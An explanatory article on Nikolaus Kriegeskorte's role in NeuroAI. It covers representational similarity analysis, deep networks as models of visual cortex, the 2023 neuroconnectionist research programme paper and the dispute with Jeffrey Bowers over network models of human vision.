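# Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's part in neuroconnectionism and NeuroAI

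## Who Kriegeskorte is and how deep networks came to be compared with brains

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte is a computational neuroscientist at Columbia University who studies how people see and uses artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI, as models of the brain. The wider field, in which neuroscience and AI inform each other, is called NeuroAI. Kriegeskorte helped to create one of the standard methods for comparing activity inside a network with activity inside a brain. In 2023, he and ten co-authors named and defended "the neuroconnectionist research programme", the practice of modelling brain and behaviour with networks mapped explicitly onto biology.

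Kriegeskorte took a master's degree at the University of Cologne, did his doctoral research at Maastricht University and held postdoctoral posts at the University of Minnesota and the US National Institute of Mental Health. From 2009 to 2017, according to his laboratory page, he led a research programme at the Medical Research Council's Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, England. He then moved to Columbia as a professor of psychology and neuroscience and director of cognitive imaging at its Zuckerman Institute. He still held those posts in August 2026, when the institute interviewed him for *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026).

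Kriegeskorte also co-founded the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference, which first met at Columbia in September 2017. In Martineau's *Q&A with Nikolaus Kriegeskorte* (2017), he recalls that two other neuroscientists, Tom Naselaris and Kendrick Kay, brought him their idea for it two years earlier and that he agreed within a few minutes. He also says in the interview that engineers want a model that performs as well as possible, while he wants one that will also "stumble and fail in ways similar to human brains".

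### Networks and the visual brain

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, or weight. A unit multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common function turns negative sums into zero. With weights of 2 and −4, inputs of 3 and 1 give a sum of 2, and the unit outputs 2. If the second input rises to 2, the sum is −2 and the unit outputs 0. Units are arranged in layers, each working on the outputs of the one before, and a network with many layers is called "deep". Convolutional networks, long the usual kind for images, apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, so an edge detector works wherever the edge is.

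Training sets the network's weights. In supervised learning, the programmer feeds the network an image with a known label, say "dog", and measures how far the output is from the right answer. An algorithm called backpropagation then computes how a small change in each weight would affect that error, and each weight is shifted slightly in the direction that reduces it. Over many images the errors shrink. Nobody specifies what the middle layers should respond to, and training uses no brain data, so the programmer has not built in any likeness between those layers and a brain. Whether brains learn by anything like backpropagation is controversial, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) point out in *Cognitive computational neuroscience*.

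Most of the comparisons concern the ventral visual stream, the brain pathway that identifies objects. It runs from the primary visual cortex at the back of the head through areas such as V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, or IT. *Neural correlates of visual learning and object representation in inferior temporal lobe* (Eldridge and Sugase-Miyamoto, 2025) places IT at the top of this pathway. Neurons in IT tend to respond to complex combinations of features. Deep networks are roughly similar. According to the Zuckerman Institute's profile of Kriegeskorte, some of their units respond to simple edges, as neurons in primary visual cortex do, and units higher up combine these into more complex shapes.

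The parallel has limits, since many networks pass signals in only one direction, from image to label, while the brain also sends them sideways and backwards. On his laboratory's page, Kriegeskorte describes vision as both a fast forward sweep and a process of inference that draws on prior knowledge of the world. He says the algorithm that would combine the two is "yet to be discovered".

### Two ways to compare a network with a brain

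Suppose a network and a person are shown the same hundred photographs. For each photograph, the network produces thousands of numbers, one per unit, and a brain scanner produces perhaps a few hundred, one per voxel. A voxel is a block of tissue about two millimetres wide whose blood oxygen level varies with the activity of the neurons inside it. It is unclear which unit corresponds to which voxel. The same problem arises even between two animals of one species. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) observed in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* that a neuron-to-neuron match cannot exist, if only because individuals have different numbers of neurons.

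In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed a way to compare brains and networks without matching their units. The experimenter measures how different the response patterns are for each pair of stimuli and records the results in a square table, the representational dissimilarity matrix, with one row and one column per stimulus. The brain's table and the network's table have the same rows and columns, so the experimenter can compare them with a simple correlation. They credited earlier work by Shepard and Chipman, who analysed similarity structures in psychology in 1970, and by Edelman, who pioneered the approach for brain scans in 1998.

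For example, two brain units might respond (5,1) to face A, (4,1) to face B and (1,5) to a house. The distance between the two face patterns is √(1² + 0²) = 1. The distance from the house pattern is √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 for face A and √(3² + 4²) = 5 for face B. A model with three units might respond (2,0,0) to face A, (2,1,0) to face B and (0,0,4) to the house, and the same formula gives a second set of distances.

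| Pair | Distance in brain (rank) | Distance in model (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Face A and face B | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Face B and house | 5 (2) | 4.6 (3) |
| Face A and house | 5.7 (3) | 4.5 (2) |

In both systems the faces lie close together and the house far off. The only difference is which face lies further from the house, and Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings, comes to 0.5. No brain unit needed a partner in the model, and the two systems did not even have the same number of units. (Kendall's tau, another rank measure, counts comparisons between pairs. Here two come out in the same order and one does not, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.)

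Many studies use a different distance, 1 minus the correlation between two patterns. *We can connect the branches of systems neuroscience*, a page from Kriegeskorte's old unit in Cambridge, the MRC CBU, explains that this distance runs from 0 for perfectly correlated patterns to 2 for perfectly anticorrelated ones. The toy case uses plain distance because with only two units a correlation is always 1 or −1.

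The other standard approach, the encoding model, does tie units to voxels. It predicts each voxel or neuron separately as a weighted sum of the network's unit activities, and regression supplies the weights. For the first brain unit above, the fitted weights are 2.5, −1 and 0.25, which reproduce its responses of 5, 4 and 1 exactly. However, three free weights could have matched any three responses to these stimuli, so an encoding model has to be tested on stimuli that were not used to fit it. This is harder with large networks because they have more weights to fit. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, had models with 99 to 2,904,000 units to test against hundreds of brain responses. They chose representational similarity analysis because fitting so many weights would have required substantial extra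 data and further assumptions. In its basic form, though, this method does not reweight the model's features, so a model with the right features in the wrong proportions can score badly.

Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017) later put both approaches into one mathematical framework, together with a third, pattern component modelling, which works with the statistical distribution of response patterns. They argued that all three evaluate the same core feature of the data, each with its own strengths, but this leaves open which one picks the right model in practice. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, tested this by simulation, where the experimenter knows the right answer. They generated responses from a set of 20 features, built a rival set by replacing five of them, and counted how often each method selected the true set across 1,000 runs.

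When the response was a plain weighted sum of the features, regression was correct 94.2% of the time. Representational similarity analysis was correct 91.6% of the time with one kind of correlation, which was not significantly different, and 85.3% with another. When the response came instead from the distances between stimuli, passed through an S-shaped curve, similarity analysis did better than regression, with 99.0% against 95.9%. But its accuracy fell to 83.4% when plain distance replaced correlation distance. In simulated brain scans whose noise spilled over between neighbouring voxels, the two methods had similar accuracies of 88.2% and 86.5%, while pattern component modelling reached 98.4%.

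The paper's most important result for deep networks is probably that fitting the models more flexibly did not consistently make them easier to tell apart. Gao and colleagues also tried a version of similarity analysis that learns a weight for each feature. In one condition, this raised the true model's correlation with unseen responses from 0.367 to 0.616, but it also raised the rival's from 0.333 to 0.585. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) gives a similar warning about flexible fits to behavioural data. A high score for one network is therefore weak evidence until its competitors have been fitted in the same way. In these simulations, the true model was also always one of the two candidates, which brain researchers cannot assume.

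### From monkeys and people to deep networks

The first big application of the method compared monkeys with humans. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used recordings of 674 IT neurons, made one cell at a time in two monkeys as they viewed 92 photographs of isolated objects for about a tenth of a second each. Four people viewed the same photographs in a scanner, and the analysis used the 316 IT voxels with the strongest visual response. Across all 4,186 pairs of images, the monkey and human dissimilarities correlated at 0.49. In both species the patterns formed an animate and an inanimate cluster, with subclusters for faces and bodies among the animate objects, although the clustering procedure used no category labels.

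The correlation was 0.51 among animate objects alone and 0.20 among inanimate ones, so the coarse split between animate and inanimate did not produce all of it. The correlation disappeared among human faces (−0.05), but that group had only 12 images, so the test had little power.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues tried several models of the day, and none reproduced the category clusters. The models were raw pixels, colour histograms, a model of primary visual cortex and one stage of HMAX, a layered model based on the biology of the visual system.

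Six years later Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte looked for a model that would. They compared 37 model representations with human and monkey IT, using 96 images (92 for the monkeys). Twenty-seven of the representations came from older models that were untrained, trained without labels, or lightly trained on 884 labelled images. Others were the successive layers of a single deep convolutional network, which Krizhevsky and colleagues had published in 2012 and trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs that included none of the test images.

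The 27 older models, pooled, reached a Kendall's tau of 0.17 with human IT. The deep network's score rose from 0.03 at its first layer to 0.24 at its seventh, then dropped to 0.13 at the eighth, which holds the scores for the 1,000 category labels. Given the noise in the scans, a perfect model would be expected to score somewhere between 0.26 and 0.48, a range called the noise ceiling. Even the seventh layer fell short of it. To close the gap, the two authors trained three simple classifiers on the seventh layer (animate or not, face or not, body or not) and combined them with the eight layers, using 11 weights fitted to the human IT data. On images left out of the fitting, this composite scored 0.38, well within the noise ceiling.

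The seventh layer's 0.24 is arguably better evidence than the composite's 0.38, though the higher number is more striking. The composite's weights were fitted to IT itself, and its classifiers drew distinctions that the experimenters already knew were present in IT. The seventh layer used no brain data. Still, refitting does not work this well for every model. The same procedure produced only 0.13 when applied to the 27 older models, so the deep network evidently contained features that they lacked.

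Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte concluded that explaining IT seems to require training with labels, but the study's design does not fully support that conclusion, because the deep network differed from the other models in architecture and amount of training as well as in its labels. Later work also found that many different networks fit the brain about equally well. In early visual cortex, a stage of HMAX did better than the deep network's best layer, scoring 0.22 against 0.17.

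The study did find a pattern that encouraged further work. Models that were more similar to human IT also tended to be more accurate at sorting animate from inanimate objects, with a correlation of 0.75. Part of this correlation is almost automatic, since IT itself separates animate from inanimate objects. But a weaker correlation (0.45) remained when the analysis included only differences within each category. Perhaps, then, building models that are good at the task also makes them more like the brain.

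### Newell's demand and the 2019 framework

Kriegeskorte and Douglas made the general case in 2018, and took its central requirement from Allen Newell, a founder of both AI and cognitive science. In his 1973 commentary "You can't play 20 questions with nature and win", Newell complained that psychologists tested one hypothesis at a time. He thought the yes-or-no answers might never reveal how the mind works, however many they collected. He argued that psychologists also had to build complete models that could perform the task, because only a running model shows what the proposed parts do when they work together.

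Kriegeskorte and Douglas argued that brain imaging had developed its own game of 20 questions. Researchers typically tested whether some mental module had a place in the brain, and the map of such places kept growing. They give the example of face perception, where researchers have found face-selective regions in people and monkeys, replicated the finding thoroughly and recorded from neurons in those regions, but still have no definitive model of how the brain recognises a face. Reading out information from brain activity does not provide such a model either, because it shows what information a region's activity contains but not how it got there.

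A model of vision should therefore be image-computable, meaning that it can take any image as input and derive its predictions from the pixels. Kriegeskorte and Douglas contrast such models with what they call oracle models, which rely on information the animal does not have, such as category labels supplied by an experimenter. An oracle model can describe what a brain region represents but cannot explain how the brain computes it. Deep networks are image-computable, and few earlier models were both image-computable and at all good at recognising objects.

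Many scientists dislike explaining one thing they do not understand with another that has millions of parameters. Kriegeskorte and Douglas reply that intelligence requires a great deal of stored knowledge, so no small model will ever account for it. They add that a network, unlike a brain, can be inspected completely, and that testing on new images guards against overfitting. Such tests do guard against overfitting, but success on them does not show that the network and the brain arrive at their responses in the same way. Kriegeskorte and Douglas accept that a network trained on labels can model how a brain processes an image but not how a child comes to see, because no child receives nearly that many labels.

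The review article *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (Richards, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) focuses on learning. Its 32 authors include Kriegeskorte and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The article starts from the fact that engineers design a network's objective function (the quantity that training improves), learning rule (how the weights change) and architecture (how the units connect), and training then determines what each unit does. Richards and colleagues argue that neuroscientists would make faster progress if they paid more attention to the same three components in the brain.

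The network in the 2014 study has a known objective (reducing error on 1,000 category labels), learning rule (small weight changes computed by backpropagation) and architecture (five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones). For the ventral stream, all three are still guesses, but experimenters can build each guess into a network and compare that network with IT.

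## The 2023 paper on the neuroconnectionist research programme

By the early 2020s, enthusiasts and sceptics could both find support in comparisons between networks and brains. Deep networks were the best available predictors of activity in visual cortex, but they also made mistakes that no person would make. In *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2023) described neuroconnectionism as a research programme, which is broader than a single theory. They argued for judging it by whether it keeps generating new knowledge, rather than by adding up the successes and failures of current networks.

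Adrien Doerig and Rowan Sommers are joint first authors of the paper, Tim Kietzmann is last author, and Kriegeskorte is tenth of eleven. According to the published statement of contributions, Doerig, Sommers, Katja Seeliger and Kietzmann started the project and wrote the first draft, and nine people contributed significantly to later versions. Kriegeskorte is in neither group and is included only under "all authors", who researched data and helped to develop the concept of the programme. His influence is easier to see in the paper's evidence. Representational similarity analysis is one of its two main methods for comparing networks with brain data, and he was last author of both studies it cites as its example of testing recurrent networks against feedforward ones.

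A second white paper from 2022 was about studying brains in order to build better AI, according to xcorr's *2022 in review*, a blog survey of about 130 publications. In it, Tony Zador and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test", which would compare how well artificial systems and animals deal with the physical world. An artificial beaver, for example, might have to build a dam. Doerig and colleagues instead want networks to explain brains, whether or not the results are useful to engineers. The two papers share a couple of authors, and a researcher can support both aims.

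### Why a failed prediction seldom refutes a theory

The physicist Pierre Duhem noticed in 1906 that a theory rarely predicts anything by itself, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine later reinforced the point. The prediction that observation O will occur follows from theory T together with auxiliary assumptions A₁, A₂ and so on. If O does not occur, logic shows only that T or at least one of the assumptions is false. This differs from the view associated with the philosopher Karl Popper, on which the failed prediction shows that T is false.

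Suppose a network is based on the theory that the brain recognises objects through a hierarchy of learned features, and the network misclassifies pictures that people find easy. The theory may be wrong, but the errors could also come from the training photographs, the learning rule or the lack of feedback connections.

Doerig and colleagues give an example from astronomy, where planets strayed from the orbits that Newton's laws predicted. Astronomers kept the laws and questioned an auxiliary assumption, the number of planets. They calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to explain the deviations, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position. Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, and astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, but nobody ever found it. Einstein's general relativity explained the deviation in 1915. Keeping Newton's laws was reasonable both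 times, and astronomers learned only later that it had been a mistake for Mercury.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos built an account of science around this problem. A research programme has a core of assumptions that its members do not normally question, surrounded by a belt of hypotheses that they test and replace. When a test fails, researchers change the belt, and they abandon the core only when defending it has become unproductive. A programme is progressive if its core keeps leading researchers to new predictions, some of which experiments confirm. It is degenerating if it produces few new ideas, repeats variations on old results or consistently fails to explain the data.

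### The core and the Goldilocks zone

Doerig and colleagues set six requirements for a model. It should specify which computations the brain carries out, and show how these produce behaviour and neural activity that experiments can test. It should work in natural settings as well as simplified laboratory ones, and start from sensory input, without human-supplied labels. It should also explain how the computations arise through changes over time, from the split-second processing of an image to years of development.

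The core consists of two assumptions. The first is that only complex, distributed and iterative models can meet these demands. In a distributed model, many units together produce the interesting behaviour, which no single unit shows. An iterative model must run step by step, because no short formula gives the result in advance. The second assumption is that artificial neural networks are a highly suitable language for such models, since they are simple enough to run on today's computers and close enough to biology to express hypotheses about the brain.

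Neural networks are in a "Goldilocks zone" between detailed biological simulations and box-and-arrow diagrams of the mind. Simulating a brain region in full biological detail would take too much computation at the scale needed for recognising objects, and the detail would hide which parts matter. A box-and-arrow diagram has too little detail to take in an image, and nobody can say which neurons belong to which box. With neural networks, researchers can add biological details one at a time to find out which are necessary.

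Much of this argument depends on the six demands. A psychologist who wants a compact account of one phenomenon, such as how people trade speed for accuracy, may not need a model that starts from pixels, and so has less reason to accept the first assumption. The programme's boundary is also looser than the definition suggests. Doerig and colleagues include language models that take words as input, not sounds or letters on a page, because a sensory front end could be added later. They exclude work that fits an engineering network to brain data without testing a biological hypothesis. That rule might have excluded some early studies that borrowed networks from engineers, although Doerig and colleagues count the best known of them among the programme's successes.

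### From a hypothesis to a test

Richards and colleagues listed the architecture, objective and learning rule as three components that a modeller chooses. Doerig and colleagues add the training data as a fourth. Each choice corresponds to a question about the brain.

| Ingredient | Question about the brain | Example of a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | What structure exists before learning? | Connections that only run forward, or also sideways and back |
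| Training data | What does experience contribute? | Standard photo collections, or more natural selections of objects |
| Objective | Why do neurons respond as they do? | Naming objects, or capturing the meaning of whole scenes |
| Learning rule | How do connections change? | Backpropagation, or Hebbian learning, which depends on local activity |

A network may have millions of weights, but the experimenter makes far fewer choices in building it and can change one choice while holding the others fixed. Comparing the resulting networks is essential because even networks with random weights can predict some neural activity.

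One example is the hypothesis that recurrent connections, which run sideways within a brain area or back to an earlier one, are important for recognising objects. Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020) tested the sideways kind in *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*. They gave each layer of a convolutional network connections to itself, so that it could keep processing an image for several time steps. These connections raised the number of weights from 11.0 million to 28.9 million, so any advantage might have come from size alone. To control for this, they built larger feedforward networks. One was deeper and also had 28.9 million weights. Another performed the same sequence of computations as the recurrent network but had separate weights for every step, 212.7 million in all.

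The networks learned to name objects in photographs from either ImageNet or ecoset, a collection whose categories are closer to what people encounter in life. On new ImageNet photographs, the recurrent network was right 64.4% of the time and the deeper control network 62.7%. On ecoset, the figures were 70.0% and 68.4%.

To compare the networks with people, Spoerer and colleagues needed reaction times for the networks. They read out an answer at eight points in the processing and took the first one that was confident enough as the response. They measured confidence by entropy, with lower entropy meaning greater confidence. For a choice between two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the network gives "animate" a probability of 0.7 at the first readout, 0.9 at the second and 0.97 at the third. The entropies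 are 0.88, 0.47 and 0.19, so the network responds at the third readout. For an easier image, it might reach 0.97 at the first readout and respond then.

Twenty people sorted 96 photographs from Kriegeskorte's earlier work into animate and inanimate, pressing a button as fast as they could. The experimenters set each network's threshold using some of the people and images, then tested the network on others. The recurrent network trained on ecoset predicted human reaction times better than every feedforward network did. The most informative comparison is with the control that had 212.7 million weights, because it performed the same sequence of computations and was better at recognising objects. Using the same connections repeatedly seems to make a network's timing more like a human's.

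However, the recurrent network trained on ImageNet was not significantly better than the deeper feedforward network trained on ecoset, so better training images may partly make up for missing recurrent connections. All the models predicted a person's reaction times less well than the average of other people's times did.

The evidence from brain activity came a year earlier, in *Recurrence is required to capture the representational dynamics of the human visual system* (2019). Kietzmann, Spoerer and colleagues used magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond, to record 15 people viewing 92 photographs. They calculated a dissimilarity matrix at each moment for three stages of the ventral stream. In the highest stage, the distinction between animate and inanimate objects peaked about 160 milliseconds after the picture appeared, but in the intermediate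 stage it peaked only at about 260 milliseconds. If signals only travelled forward, the intermediate stage would be expected to peak first.

Kietzmann and colleagues then trained recurrent and feedforward networks to reproduce these changing matrices. They trained the networks on 141,000 other images from the same categories and tested them on the original 92 photographs, using brain data that the networks had not been fitted to. Each unit in the feedforward networks could build up its activity over time, which made the comparison with the recurrent networks fairer. The table gives the correlation between model and brain in how the average distance between response patterns changed over time.

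| Stage of the ventral stream | Recurrent network | Feedforward network |
|---|---|---|
| Early (V1 to V3) | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Intermediate | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| High-level (including IT) | 0.97 | 0.47 |

An average distance is a coarse target, with one number for each moment, but the recurrent networks also did better when the comparison used the whole matrix and when the same networks had to predict separate brain scans of the same people. The experiment shows that a recurrent architecture can reproduce these dynamics and that feedforward networks of similar size did so much less well. A more important limit is that the networks learned from brain data, so the experiment does not show that a network trained only to recognise objects would develop the same dynamics. Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*,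 have since added evidence from the human brain that recurrence matters.

### Is the programme progressive?

Doerig and colleagues tell the history of visual modelling as a series of problems and repairs. It starts with the neocognitron, a layered network that Kunihiko Fukushima based on findings about cells in the visual system. Its descendant HMAX matched how well people detect animals at a glance, but not the activity patterns in IT. Deep convolutional networks then matched activity along the whole ventral stream. But they needed huge numbers of labelled images, could misclassify an image after tiny changes to it, made different errors from people on degraded pictures, and could not reproduce how brain activity unfolds in time.

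Recurrence partly solved the timing problem. Self-supervised learning, in which a network gets its training signal from the images themselves, addressed the need for labels, and the resulting networks matched brain data as well as or better than those trained on labels. This weakened Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte's 2014 conclusion that explaining IT seems to require labels. It counts in the programme's favour that its own members' claims had to be revised. Researchers also found matches between networks and the dorsal stream, a visual pathway involved in movement and action.

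This history shows that the models improved, but it is weaker evidence of progress in Lakatos's sense, which requires new predictions that turn out to be true. In most of the episodes, researchers already knew of a mismatch and changed the model to reduce it. Anatomists, for example, knew about recurrent connections long before anyone added them to these networks. The paper gives better examples of new predictions elsewhere. In one, experimenters used a network to design images that would drive neurons in area V4, and the images drove them more strongly than any natural picture tested. In another, a map of objects derived from a network predicted what neurons would respond to in a part of IT that nobody had characterised.

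In 2014, the networks that did best on engineering benchmarks were also better at predicting brain activity, which was encouraging. Doerig and colleagues reported that by 2023, newer engineering networks performed better on their tasks but matched neural data less well, so neuroscientists could no longer just borrow the latest model. According to xcorr, Nonaka and colleagues tested whether successive network layers match successive visual areas. They found that shallower networks did best, but even these reproduced the brain's hierarchy only coarsely.

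Adding biological detail does not guarantee a better match to brain data either. MouseNet, a network laid out like the mouse visual cortex, matched mouse brain data less well than an ordinary engineering network did. This may be because it was trained on ImageNet, whose categories are of little use to a mouse. But this defence again relies on an auxiliary assumption, which needs to be tested separately.

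### Signposts or roadblocks

Doerig and colleagues discuss three prominent failures, which they call "signposts" because they point to what researchers should try next. The best known involves adversarial images, which are altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a network's answer completely. Training on such images makes networks more robust, but people do not learn to see that way, so Doerig and colleagues consider it a questionable strategy for modelling human cognition. Giving the first layer features like those of primary visual cortex has had some success. An influential explanation for these errors is that the networks have learned real patterns in the training photographs that predict the label but that people cannot detect. If so, the problem may lie more in the training data and task than in the use of networks as such. Whether richer data would make networks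 more human-like was still an open question in 2023.

Texture bias is the second failure. People classify objects mainly by overall shape, while standard networks of the time relied more on texture. If a cat's outline is filled with elephant skin, people see a cat, but these networks tend to classify it as an elephant. Training on images with scrambled textures, or on much larger collections, reduces the problem. The discovery also prompted experiments on the brain, one of which suggested that IT itself may encode something like texture. If so, networks might resemble IT and still behave differently from people, and modellers would have to look for shape perception elsewhere.

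The third dispute is about symbols. Anyone who understands "the dog chased the cat" also understands "the cat chased the dog", and critics have long argued that networks lack the structured representations that make this possible. Doerig and colleagues replied that networks can in principle implement any such system, as even the critics accept. This is true but does not help much, because a framework that can express every hypothesis gets no support from being able to express the right one. Their stronger argument was that new objectives, such as conversation with people, had already brought language models closer to human reasoning. Language models have since become far better at mathematics and formal reasoning, which makes it hard to maintain that networks cannot handle symbols, although it does not show how brains do so.

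All three failures led to new research, but that alone cannot show that a programme is progressive, because researchers in a degenerating programme also produce new work. The paper lists signs of degeneration but does not specify how many unsolved problems, or years without a solution, would be enough. It does not compare the programme's record with a rival's. Several of its authors also contributed important results to the programme they are judging.

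A stricter test would be whether a repair for one failure also fixes others it was not designed for. Recurrence does fairly well here. The networks that Kietzmann and colleagues fitted to the timing of brain activity also predicted data from a different kind of brain scan, and they classified new images correctly 73.9% of the time, against about 64% for the feedforward networks. Texture training does worse, since Doerig and colleagues cite a study in which randomising textures had a negligible effect on how networks process the image as a whole. By this test, the programme looks progressive in some areas and stalled in others, a weaker verdict than the paper's "highly progressive".

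### Guest and Martin's critique

In *On logical inference over brains, behaviour, and artificial neural networks*, Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin (2023) question how researchers move from claims about a model to claims about the mind. Researchers often base this inference on a resemblance between the model's performance and human behaviour or brain activity. However, a network may predict brain activity well through a mechanism quite unlike the brain's. Doerig and colleagues accept this, so they want each model tested against behaviour and neural data at several levels.

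Guest and Martin (2025), in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, use formal logic to distinguish two traditions. Classical connectionists, before about 2010, built networks to explore what their theories implied. One of them, James McClelland, warned that a good fit never proves a model gives the true explanation. Guest and Martin say modern connectionists treat prediction itself as the goal, and give the example of the neuroscientist Josh McDermott, who described the field's goal as predicting how systems will behave. They cite a 2015 review by Kriegeskorte as an example of the rise of networks as models of the brain. They also argue that the field often fails to follow its own arguments to their conclusions.

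Doerig and colleagues only partly fit the modern camp. They write that fitting data is not enough for understanding, and that networks are a language for stating hypotheses. Their history of the programme is more open to the criticism, because most of the advances in it are closer matches between a network's activity and a brain's, and even a series of such matches could come from the wrong mechanism.

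## The dispute with Jeffrey Bowers over models of human vision

A larger dispute also centred on the worry that networks might match brains through the wrong mechanism. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, argued with Malhotra and other colleagues in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023) that good scores on brain data are weak evidence that networks see as people do. They added that networks fail many of the experiments psychologists have used to study human vision. The article appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints long articles with commentaries by other researchers and the authors' response. Kriegeskorte was the last of fifteen authors on one commentary.

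Bowers and colleagues' criticism covered some of Kriegeskorte's own work. They quoted four papers that call deep networks the leading or best models of the visual brain, and he was an author of two of them.

### How a high score can mislead

Bowers and colleagues distinguish two kinds of test. In a prediction-based study, researchers show a varied set of images to a network and to a person or animal, and score how well the network predicts the person's or animal's responses. In a controlled experiment, they change a variable, such as texture, to test a hypothesis about what the responses depend on.

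One of their examples of a prediction-based study is Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte's comparison of models with IT. The photographs in that study differed in many ways at once. Faces, for instance, share colour and texture as well as shape, so an overall score cannot show which of these features the network and the brain both use. Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their match to brains and behaviour, has the same problem. It includes data from an experiment that compared photographs with line drawings to test how much shape matters, but it averages over the two conditions.

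A toy case shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a brain area responds only to shape and a network responds only to texture.

| Image | Brain (shape) | Network (texture) | Predicted brain response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Dog | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Elephant | 6 | 60 | 6 |
| Cat shape with elephant skin | 1 | 60 | 6 |

An encoding model fitted to the three ordinary photographs would divide the network's response by ten and make perfect predictions. Representational similarity analysis would also give a perfect score, because the distances between the animals have the same order in the brain (1, 4 and 5) as in the network (10, 40 and 50). Testing on new photographs would not reveal the problem, because a photograph of a horse has both a horse's shape and a horse's coat.

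The mismatch appears only when shape and texture conflict. For the cat with elephant skin, the encoding model predicts a response of 6, but the brain area's response is 1. For the cat, the elephant and this hybrid, the rank correlation between the two sets of distances is −0.5. In a real test with such an image, a network classified it as "elephant" with 63.9% confidence, and "cat" was not among its top three classifications.

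Bowers and colleagues also describe simulations by Dujmović and others that used recordings from monkey IT. The researchers added small patches of pixels to photographs, with positions that indicated the category, and trained a network to classify the images. The network learned to use the patches. With some placements, it was as similar to IT as networks trained on ordinary photographs, although monkey IT does not rely on such patches to recognise objects.

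However, the scores rose when the experimenters placed the patches so that the distances between them mirrored the distances between categories in IT, and fell with other placements. The simulations therefore show that a confound can produce a high score, but not that confounds explain the scores of networks trained on ordinary photographs. The worry is still serious because shape and texture are correlated in ordinary photographs, and many networks rely on texture.

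The rankings can also be unstable. One network scored 0.783 on a Brain-Score test for primary visual cortex, which put it in the top 10, but 0.245 on another test for the same area, which put it outside the top 110. Across networks, scores on the two tests correlated at only 0.42, so an average of two such tests is a poor guide to which network is more like primary visual cortex.

### What networks get wrong in controlled experiments

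Most of the target article describes experiments in which networks and people differ. In one, Erdogan and Jacobs asked people to judge how similar unfamiliar three-dimensional objects looked. The best network agreed with people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model based on Bayesian inference reached 87%.

Another experiment concerned the relations between an object's parts. People learned to identify objects made of a few connected lines and then saw altered versions. They rarely mistook a version for the original when one line had moved from above its neighbour to below it, but often did when two lines had moved without changing any such relation, even though this changed more of the image. Networks classified both versions as the original, even after explicit training on the relations. This failure is more useful to a modeller than a low overall score because it shows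 something specific that the networks lack.

The catalogue also covers Kriegeskorte's 2015 comparison of adversarial images to the visual illusions that people experience. Bowers and colleagues reply that the networks' errors are nothing like human illusions. The comparison may still be loosely fair, since both are systematic mistakes, but a model of human vision should make the same mistakes as people.

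Bowers and colleagues also question whether training a network to name objects is the right starting point. They think the visual system evolved under many pressures and builds a representation of the objects in the world, which people use for reasoning and action as well as naming. They cite a computer experiment in which simulated robots selected only for doing something new walked further than robots selected for walking far. Their argument is a good reason to try other training objectives, but it does little to justify giving up on networks, since modellers can choose the objective.

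### The commentary by Golan and colleagues

Most of the people who wrote the 2023 paper on neuroconnectionism, including Kriegeskorte, also signed the commentary *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*. In it, Golan, Taylor and colleagues agreed that psychologists had found many features of human vision that networks should explain but do not. But they pointed out that no other kind of model explains all the data either.

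Their main argument rests on theorems from 1993 and 2007 about recurrent networks. A dynamical system is anything whose state changes according to a fixed rule, dx/dt = f(x, u), where x is the state and u the input. Roughly, the theorems show that for any reasonably smooth f, any limited period and any margin of error above zero, some recurrent network with enough units will stay within that margin of the system's behaviour throughout the period. If the brain is a dynamical system of this kind, some recurrent network can approximate it.

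No experiment could therefore refute neural networks as a class. Golan and colleagues conclude that networks are best understood as a language for stating hypotheses, and that experiments can refute each of these hypotheses. Like Doerig and colleagues, they think the long list of failures drives progress.

Golan and colleagues also call the choice between benchmarks and controlled experiments a false one. Controlled experiments address specific questions, but the experimenter's theory shapes them, and they may miss what makes vision difficult in realistic conditions. Studies with many natural images can compare many models on rich data, but they "risk inconclusive results" because they are not designed to decide between mechanisms. Golan and colleagues want models that can account for both kinds of data and everything in between.

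Finally, Golan and colleagues defend calling neural networks the "current best" models of human vision. They argue that networks are image-computable, which gives experimenters more chances to prove them wrong, and that only networks recognise objects about as well as people do. They add that networks predict people's errors, reaction times and brain activity imperfectly, but better than the alternatives.

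### The response, and who was right

In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues replied that Golan and colleagues were defending networks against "an imaginary critique", and that nobody had claimed that the failure of one network refutes them all. They are right about their earlier article, whose conclusions concern current networks. The first of the four modelling approaches it recommended was to keep working with networks while changing their architecture, training and objectives. Even so, they counted seven commentaries that had read the article as a call to abandon networks.

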